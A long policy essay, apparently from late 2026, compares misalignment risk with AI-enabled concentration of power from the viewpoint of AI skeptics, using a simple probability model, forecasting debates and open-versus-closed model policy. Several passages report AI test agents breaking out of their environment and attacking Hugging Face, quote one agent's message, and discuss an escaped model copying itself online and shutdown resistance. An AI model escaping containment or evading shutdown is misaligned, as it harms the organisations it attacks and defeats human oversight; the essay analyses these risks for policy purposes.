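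Showing that the resulting rule would be stable is much harder. Some earlier surveillance states, which depended on human staff, fell despite their surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had tens of thousands of officers and even more informers, but the government still fell in the autumn of 1989. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces didn't open fire. The regime had plenty of information about its opponents, but it could no longer count on people to use force against them.

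AI might remove that weakness by replacing the people, as in the coup scenarios. LawAI points out that conscience and fear of prison give soldiers and civil servants reasons to resist abuses, and that an AI system built for obedience would have neither. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* compares autonomous weapons to rulers' old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they would feel less sympathy for the people they controlled. Machines would make this possible on a much larger scale and would be harder to bribe.

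These are good reasons to fear AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, but they apply much less well to AI that can only help them. After Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, they hired significantly fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This reduces the number of people a ruler has to rely on, and a smaller force is easier to pay well and watch closely. But officers still had to read what the software produced and make the arrests.

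Limited AI could also help a regime earlier, before anyone has to decide whether to shoot. The Leipzig marches had grown week by week as people saw others take part and come home safely. If the police had identified and quietly visited those at the first few marches, the crowd might never have reached 70,000. Beraja and colleagues mention similar methods, such as spotting new faces at a protest and tracking suspicious people in their daily lives, though their evidence for them is anecdotal.

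Their results don't show how well this would work in a crisis. They measured AI's effect on unrest that varies with the weather, and an economic collapse or a split among a country's leaders would put a regime under far more strain. Until AI can replace most of a regime's staff, they can still change sides in such a crisis. Low expectations of AI are therefore a fair reason to doubt that today's AI could make a dictatorship permanent, but a poor reason to doubt that it could help one last longer. A government that survives another twenty years can buy the AI that companies develop in the meantime.

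## Do the two risks fall together?

Someone who expects little from AI has reason to worry less about both risks, but that reason may be much stronger for one than for the other. A simple model shows when this happens.

Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period that matters for today's priorities. If it arrives, m is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe and c is the chance of extreme power concentration. Limited AI might also help a ruler who already has police and an army to escape every check, so let f be the chance of extreme concentration if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Then:

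> misalignment risk = pm
>
> concentration risk = pc + (1 − p)f

Suppose m and c are both 20% and f is 2%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Chance of transformative AI (p) | Misalignment risk | Concentration risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | about 2.1% |

Both risks fall as p falls, but misalignment risk falls toward zero while concentration risk falls only toward f. At p = 50%, the two risks are nearly equal. For someone who puts p at 0.5%, extreme concentration of power is about twenty times as likely as a misalignment catastrophe.

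The two risks fall together only if f is very small compared with p. If f were 0.1%, concentration risk at p = 5% would be about 1.1%, close to the misalignment risk of 1%. At p = 0.5%, with the same f, concentration would be twice as likely as misalignment. So the more confident skeptics are that transformative AI isn't coming, the smaller f has to be for them to treat the two risks alike.

The model needs a definition of transformative AI based on ability, because one based on effects would automatically make f close to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a suitable definition, AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Its analysis covers roughly the first line of the model. Growiec and Prettner study AI takeovers that follow transformative AI and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, which they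 say would raise the total risk.

The model also simplifies by keeping m and c fixed while p changes. If transformative AI comes late, people may have more time to prepare, and both m and c could fall. The argument that people can control AI without aligning it lowers m but not c. If it halved m to 10%, misalignment risk at p = 50% would drop to 5%, while concentration risk would still be 11%. One risk can therefore fall without the other, even for someone who expects a great deal from AI.

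### Misalignment without transformative AI

It may seem unfair to give concentration an extra term and misalignment none. Let g be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if transformative AI doesn't arrive:

> misalignment risk = pm + (1 − p)g

With g at 0.5%, the misalignment risks for the three values of p become about 10.3%, 1.5% and 0.6%. At the third value, concentration is about three and a half times as likely as misalignment, instead of twenty times. If g were 2%, like f, the two risks would be equal for every value of p. They would fall together, but never below 2%, so low expectations still wouldn't justify dismissing them.

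The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to think g isn't zero. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes a message one agent wrote before breaking out of its test environment: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) warns that a model able to escape could eventually copy itself to computers elsewhere on the internet. Doing so wouldn't require AI that can do every job.

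But much more would have to happen after that to cause a catastrophe. An escaped model would have to keep finding computers to run on while people tried to shut it down, whereas a ruler who uses limited AI already controls a state. This is a reason to put g below f. The gap is smaller if a long failure of several power grids counts as a catastrophe than if only human extinction does.

Some harms that could occur without transformative AI don't fit neatly under either f or g. Misaligned systems and powerful companies could both contribute to the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), and a skeptic who looked at each separately might miss their combined effect.

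### Two thresholds and a ceiling

The same result holds without probabilities. Suppose AI must reach one level of capability before it could cause a misalignment catastrophe, and another before a small group could use it to gain extreme power. The skeptic believes AI won't pass some ceiling in the period that matters.

If the ceiling on AI capabilities is below both thresholds, low expectations justify dismissing both risks. If it is between the thresholds, low expectations rule out only the catastrophe with the higher one. If it is above both, they rule out neither, although good control or strong institutions might still prevent both.

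Seizing extreme power probably takes less AI capability for a president with a loyal army than for a rogue AI system, though it may take more for a chief executive with no army. To dismiss extreme concentration of power altogether, the skeptic has to expect AI capabilities to stay below the lowest of these thresholds, which is probably the president's.

Misalignment may also become dangerous well before AI reaches the superintelligence that Newport doubts. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) argue that AI of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity's survival.

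Slow diffusion limits how widely people use AI, and misalignment may require less adoption than concentration of power does, even if it requires more capability. A coup needs at least one army or agency to adopt AI, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company's own tests. The claim that "AI will be limited" therefore doesn't establish which risk is reduced, because a capability ceiling could rule out misalignment but not concentration, while slow diffusion could reduce some forms of concentration more than it reduces misalignment.

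### Can anyone estimate these risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the percentages. In their AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they still list as foundational, they look for a way a forecaster could justify such numbers to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the count would probably give a very low estimate, but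 it would be for today's technology, not the technology people are worried about.

Forecasters can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. AI has no equivalent theory. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), people disagree about both how the catastrophic scenarios would unfold and what numbers to put into them.

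That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

Good track records don't settle who is right, because people can earn them without being good at judging rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scored better.

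They object to governments using estimates of such risks, especially to restrict people's freedom, when nobody can explain where the numbers came from, though they don't object to making the estimates as an academic exercise.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone who talks about the future is making estimates, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that numbers make those estimates clear enough to compare. In her example, an optimist puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The optimist, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

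The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk if it happens already multiply to one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million risk the optimist started with. This error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the optimist had just said "negligible".

Her evidence that forecasts are accurate is less relevant. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, while some newspapers were still saying Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on February 24. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, where there are many past events to learn from.

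Another reply, from Price (2023) in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that people often have to decide without good statistics. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had data from large trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is imperfect, because the engineers who warned about the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had designed the part that failed, and nobody knows a future AI system that well.

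Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a government shouldn't ban something because a survey produced 3% instead of 0.3%. But their objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who says nobody can estimate the risk can't then say it is low enough to ignore. They come close to giving a number themselves when they discuss Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist while putting the chance of doom at 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which would put their own limit near 0.015%.

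The objection also affects some parts of the model more than others. Estimates of f can draw on the well-studied history of coups and dictatorships, whereas nobody has seen a misaligned superintelligence. That history doesn't make 2% the right figure, since AI could change how long dictatorships last.

### Which positions are consistent?

Low expectations are compatible with quite different views of the two risks:

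- *Dismiss both.* This is consistent if AI will stay below both thresholds. The skeptic has to show that AI will be too weak to make a ruler with an army unremovable, as well as too weak to take over by itself.
- *Dismiss misalignment but worry about extreme concentration.* AI may end up between the two thresholds. Or it may become very capable while people remain good at controlling it, including people who want to seize power.
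- *Dismiss both catastrophes but worry about ordinary concentration.* Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this. It requires a reason to think that courts, voters and competitors will stop ordinary power from becoming extreme.
- *Worry about misalignment but dismiss extreme concentration.* Someone might trust a country's institutions but not its computer security, or think that AI will be too hard to control for a plotter to rely on it.
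- *Expect slow economic change but worry about both.* Weak growth in productivity says little about what an army or a rogue agent could do.

Derek Thompson holds a mixed view of this kind. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labor market slowly, but worries much more than they do about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They disagree with him about the danger but accept that the two views are compatible. They explain that their forecast about jobs depends on organizations adopting AI slowly. Attackers don't have to wait for that adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

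A position is inconsistent if it assumes a different limit on AI's abilities for each risk. A skeptic might call AI too unreliable to plan a cyberattack, then warn that a president could use it to plan cyberattacks on every opponent, without explaining how the president's staff would make up for its mistakes. People who fear misalignment can make the reverse error, assuming that a system would be brilliant if it resisted human control but only an ordinary office tool if a chief executive controlled it.

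A claim about AI's goals doesn't involve this kind of switch. One person who argued with Platformer's Casey Newton about the Hugging Face attack said that the only intent comes from the prompt. If so, AI could be extremely powerful and still dangerous only when people misuse it. This view is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with the attack. Newton replies that AI companies train their models to achieve objectives, and that the models are going to greater and greater lengths to do so.

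It is also inconsistent to demand a solid estimate for only one of the risks. A skeptic may refuse to consider misalignment until someone can calculate its probability, then treat AI-enabled tyranny as likely without any calculation. Tyranny has more historical precedent than misalignment, but not enough to produce a reliable percentage.

### Does a small chance of a vast harm still deserve priority?

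Even a consistent skeptic may have to act on a small risk. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For an AI disaster that threatens the whole species, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the rate is roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

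This standard is extremely demanding. In the original model, with m at 20%, a skeptic would have to put the chance of transformative AI below one in two million to meet it. At p = 0.5%, misalignment risk is 0.1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 0.1% risk would mean eight million expected deaths.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion using economics. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, even when the risk is low. If the planner can't eliminate the risk, it may be better not to build transformative AI at all. Building it could be the better choice if people's well-being in a given year has no upper limit, because the benefits of enormous wealth could then outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, they find that the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

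Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. By the same logic, if extinction is almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, then preventing it must always come first, however unlikely it is. Price replies that the risks experts have claimed for AI are far from tiny. This won't persuade a skeptic who distrusts those experts. But even a skeptic who gives misalignment a 0.1% chance isn't facing Pascal's problem, because people treat a one-in-a-thousand risk as serious in ordinary life. The comparison fits someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion and is still told that preventing it must come first.

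Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They say that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. But someone who gave each safeguard a 68% chance of working, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the risk at about 1%, and that level of confidence doesn't seem unreasonable. Lowering the risk to one in 10 million would take about 98% confidence in each, which is much harder to defend for a safeguard that is needed only after others have failed.

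Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI. Both can be right, since they have different decisions in mind. A small chance of catastrophe can justify funding research into whether AI systems hide their goals, but still be too small to justify banning them.

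A small chance of vast harm also isn't enough to decide which problem comes first, since nuclear war and extreme power concentration fit that description too. Priority depends on how much good an extra dollar or researcher would do. In the model at p = 0.5%, extreme power concentration is about twenty times as likely as a misalignment catastrophe, so misalignment would have to be about twenty times worse, or that much easier to prevent, to deserve equal priority. People who think extinction is far worse than a tyranny that might eventually end could still put misalignment first, but anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would put concentration first, however little they expected from AI.

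## Do skeptics who dismiss both still want control of AI spread widely?

Someone who dismisses both catastrophes can still object to a few companies or officials controlling AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that limiting who may have powerful AI would make society more fragile, and they want governments to encourage competition and open models instead. They mostly have in mind harms that older technologies have already caused, such as monopolies and computer worms.

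### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips, require a license to build or distribute a powerful model, or ban open-weight models because it can't control who downloads them.

*Resilience* means preparing society to absorb harm from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach because they think AI's risks are too hard to identify before people start using it. They say making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than trying to predict it, but often nobody can be sure what caused the harm.

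Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. Criminals can use AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would frustrate many honest users, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into spam filters, browser warnings, operating system security features and employee training. These defenses work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. In a 2024 essay, they compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

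They also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organizations already publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich country can easily afford even the most expensive training run. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more and more data centers, and criminals would ignore the licensing rules. If the policy worked for a while, society might come to rely on it and neglect other defenses, so a stolen model could then do great damage.

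The argument about enforcement is weaker for the most advanced models, which need large numbers of advanced chips. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but the US government treats chips as one. In November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips to make it harder for China to train its best models on them, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The controls can be evaded, though, and the same report mentions a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

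Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their opposition to export controls. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, and they listed export controls as a form of it. In 2026 they called controls on chips a modest step that reasonable people can disagree about, although they doubted that such controls could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by more than a few months.

### Four groups of measures

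Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

1. *Protect the foundations of democracy*, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
2. *Build the capacity to respond.* Governments can fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts, cooperate with other countries and teach people about AI.
3. *Prepare for particular harms.* This includes early warning systems, incident reports, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.
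4. *Spread control.* Governments can promote competition, including through open models, make AI widely available for defense, and divide oversight among several regulators instead of creating one with authority over everything.

They expect the first three groups of measures to help whatever AI becomes. Spreading control would help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, since a government can watch three labs more easily than thousands of people running their own copies. They recommend spreading control cautiously for now and being ready to change course. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later added that efforts to build resilience should also address more diffuse harms, because nobody can predict how AI will affect society.

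Their caution about the fourth group would make little sense if they were certain that AI will stay normal. It also has a practical problem, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government that changes its mind can stop the next release but can't recall the last one. This matters little if each release is only slightly more capable than the one before, but a lot if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities that nobody noticed before its release.

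### Reasons that don't depend on a catastrophe

A skeptic who dismisses both catastrophes still has four reasons to want control of AI spread widely. The most familiar is market power. If a few companies sell the only good models, they can charge more and dictate terms, and locked-in customers can do little about it. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, the companies ask for more competition and for Americans to have greater control over the technology they rely on.

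The signatories aren't neutral, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. But businesses seem to want the choice. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Chinese open-weight models are becoming more popular with American companies because they cost less than models from OpenAI and Anthropic and perform well enough.

Shared vulnerabilities are another reason. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Ordinary software flaws are enough to cause this problem. But the solution is a variety of models, which open release doesn't guarantee. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built one of their models on a version of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight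 model, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi too. If most businesses downloaded the same free model, they would all share its flaws.

Outside researchers also need access to advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build them, only those companies' employees can study them in depth. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes a similar problem at Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it. The company tried to analyze the break-in with leading closed models, but this meant sending them real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. So it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending its data to anyone else.

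Finally, a government that decides who may have AI gains power over everyone who builds or uses it. People who distrust officials with control over what others may publish can object for that reason alone. But open models don't stop a government from using AI itself. Even if facial recognition had been free for anyone to download, Chinese police could still have bought it to use against protesters.

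None of these reasons requires believing in either catastrophe. They do assume that wide access won't cause a different one, such as an attack by terrorists or criminals, who can also download open models. Slow diffusion doesn't protect against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument that AI helps defenders enough to make up for this. Their best evidence is automated tools that search software for flaws. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was rough, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. A software company can use AI to find and fix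 flaws in its products, but that does little to protect a hospital that never installs the fixes.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models spread control only if they are good enough to replace closed ones. Uren reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. The institute compared Chinese models released in mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI also announced in July, seemed to be a significant advance on the April models. One index ranked it second among all models and another ranked it third, though Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed ones.

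The same lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. If progress is gradual, a business that uses last winter's best model loses little. But if one lab's AI began to improve itself, being seven months behind could leave everyone else with far weaker systems. Open models therefore limit a leading company most if AI develops gradually, as skeptics expect.

Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion piece, argues that even a lab with self-improving AI would lead by only a month or two before its rivals caught up. That fits the race so far, in which the leading lab has changed regularly. A short lead is less reassuring if the leader gains more in that time than its rivals can match.

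Defenders can also use the lag to prepare. Uren expects open models to be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face soon, and research from May 2026 shows that people can quickly remove these models' safeguards. He suspects that the American and Chinese governments will restrict them. According to The Straits Times, American officials still hadn't done so by November, but they were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

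### The danger of emergency powers

Derek Thompson, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, thinks AI's dangers call for "extraordinary" regulation that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. His main reason is that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't anticipate. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they admit that Thompson doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants, so they are partly answering their own idea of what his position would require.

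They consider a policy more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, without clear evidence that the harm will happen.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a terrorist might misuse.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

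Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about executive power centers on the third feature. Resilience requires many people to cooperate. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and hospitals and utilities have to fix their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think decades of added procedures and veto points have made the US government bad at this. A president can act alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. They say restrictions on AI companies are tempting for this reason, and because it is satisfying to place the burden on the companies that create the risks.

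Narayanan and Kapoor also expect such government powers to grow. If the government stopped one company from selling a dangerous model, people could use a similar open model or pay for a rival's. To keep the ability from spreading, the government would have to restrict those too and end up deciding what AI research people may publish. The next powerful technology would raise the same questions. They therefore ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

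Their historical examples are mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized posting any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The government also restricted encryption software but later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. But terrorists' use of dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance, which Americans accepted.

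Later events give their worry some support. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had ranked a rumored order on voluntary testing as relatively mild. On June 2, President Trump signed such an order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that AI companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency will run classified tests. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) was describing the arrangement as licensing in practice. The administration still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

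According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order also included a resilience measure, which told agencies to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled threats.

But the case against extraordinary powers doesn't apply to every strict rule. If Congress openly passed a licensing law, it wouldn't bypass ordinary lawmaking. Rules for how companies test their models would be even less extraordinary, because the companies' own tests have already caused harm. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls for such rules. The summer's attacks, which also hit government websites in Australia and the United States, happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late.

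### Four policies in two futures

Some policies would have quite different effects if AI became transformative. Competition, for example, protects customers but makes it hard for any lab to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a lab that delays a release may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

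Transparency helps in either case, but only if someone can act on what they learn. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared independent monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

| Policy | If AI stays limited | If AI becomes transformative |
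|---|---|---|
| Open release | Gives customers an alternative and lets outsiders study models, but attackers get them too | Weakens any one group's hold on AI if open models keep up, but nobody can recall a dangerous one |
| Competition policy | Lowers prices and makes it less likely that everyone depends on one flawed model | Makes it harder for one lab to dominate, but pushes rivals to take risks |
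| Licensing | Can protect established companies and gives officials power over what people publish | Lets a government watch a few labs closely, but leaves transformative AI in the hands of those labs and that government |
| Transparency rules | Help customers, courts and researchers find ordinary failures | Can give early warning of misaligned systems or a secret lead |

Narayanan and Kapoor think that defending against a superintelligent system favors central control of AI, while defending against people who misuse AI favors spreading control widely. Their argument leaves out people who expect transformative AI but fear a coup more than misalignment. These people have a strong reason to oppose central control even if AI turns out to be far from a normal technology, because a president who decides which labs may operate is also well placed to use their systems to seize power.

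*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) proposes a compromise that would allow open release where people can manage the risks, combined with safety thresholds and spending on public preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can work here, because a measure that reduces one kind of risk can make the other worse. Thresholds would at least remove the conflict over weak models, which nobody has much reason to restrict. For the strongest models, someone would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, which comes close to licensing.

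### What both sides accept

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and the team that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The two groups disagree sharply about when AI will be able to do virtually everything people can. The three AI 2027 writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. But they all agree that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches that level, and that it wouldn't be normal if it got there within a decade.

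They also agree on a good deal of policy:

- Fund research on alignment, but also develop controls that work if alignment fails.
- Don't give today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
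- Build enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Help AI spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it.
- Watch for any company that is improving its AI rapidly in secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they still want governments to look out for a secret intelligence explosion, because secrecy would prevent oversight even if AI turned out to be less transformative than their co-authors expect. Openness about new models would also make it harder to seize power, since an executive who plans to use a hidden lead needs to keep it hidden.

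The two sides took no joint position on open models, licensing or competition, the policies that most directly determine who controls AI. Everything on their list could work as well with three AI companies as with thirty, so a skeptic could support all of it without wanting control of AI spread widely.

They also disagree about slowing AI down. In December 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, argued that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government-imposed pause would be a clear case of restricting people because of expected harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs an especially strong justification.

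### What other skeptics want

Not all the other writers who expect little from AI want to spread control of it. A regulator could provide the outside intervention Newport wants without changing the number of labs. Acemoglu objects to what the labs are building as well as to their power, so ten companies competing to replace workers wouldn't satisfy him.

Some people want as little new policy as possible. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump planned to sign a stronger version of the June order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR called the voluntary version Trump eventually signed a workable starting point.

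People can oppose regulation whatever they expect from AI, but skeptics have a distinct reason to. If no lab can stay ahead for long, as the Mint article suggests, competition may spread control without the government's help. This position is consistent with low expectations, because a forecast about AI doesn't determine how much to trust markets or officials. The argument's weak point is lock-in, which could keep customers with one supplier even after rivals match that supplier's model.

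## How have the skeptics' predictions fared?

By December 2026, the prediction that AI would soon stop improving had fared badly, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer. The prediction that businesses would take a long time to benefit had fared much better. Narayanan and Kapoor also made specific predictions about persuasion and forecasting, and new results cast doubt on both.

### No ceiling yet on checkable tasks

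Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of math problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means its problems are now too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

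The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors probably lowered earlier scores, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if they had cut the 2025 models' scores in half, the starting point would have been only about 10%.

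ARC-AGI-3 is less like school mathematics. It puts a model in small game-like environments without explaining the rules, and the model has to experiment to work out what it is supposed to do. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports this result and a second score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

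The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which doesn't favor any company's models, and considers that score the fair one for comparisons. For the higher score, it used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's record of what has happened so far. A skeptic can reasonably say that the 99.9% isn't the model's achievement alone, but people use models with this kind of software, and a ceiling on AI wouldn't matter much if ordinary engineering could raise it. Even the lower score is a huge improvement in six months.

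A larger claim followed in November, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A claim that big needs better support than a newsletter, and the case against an imminent ceiling doesn't depend on it.

### Longer tasks

METR, one of the outside organizations that reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which in simplified form is:

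> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and an AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

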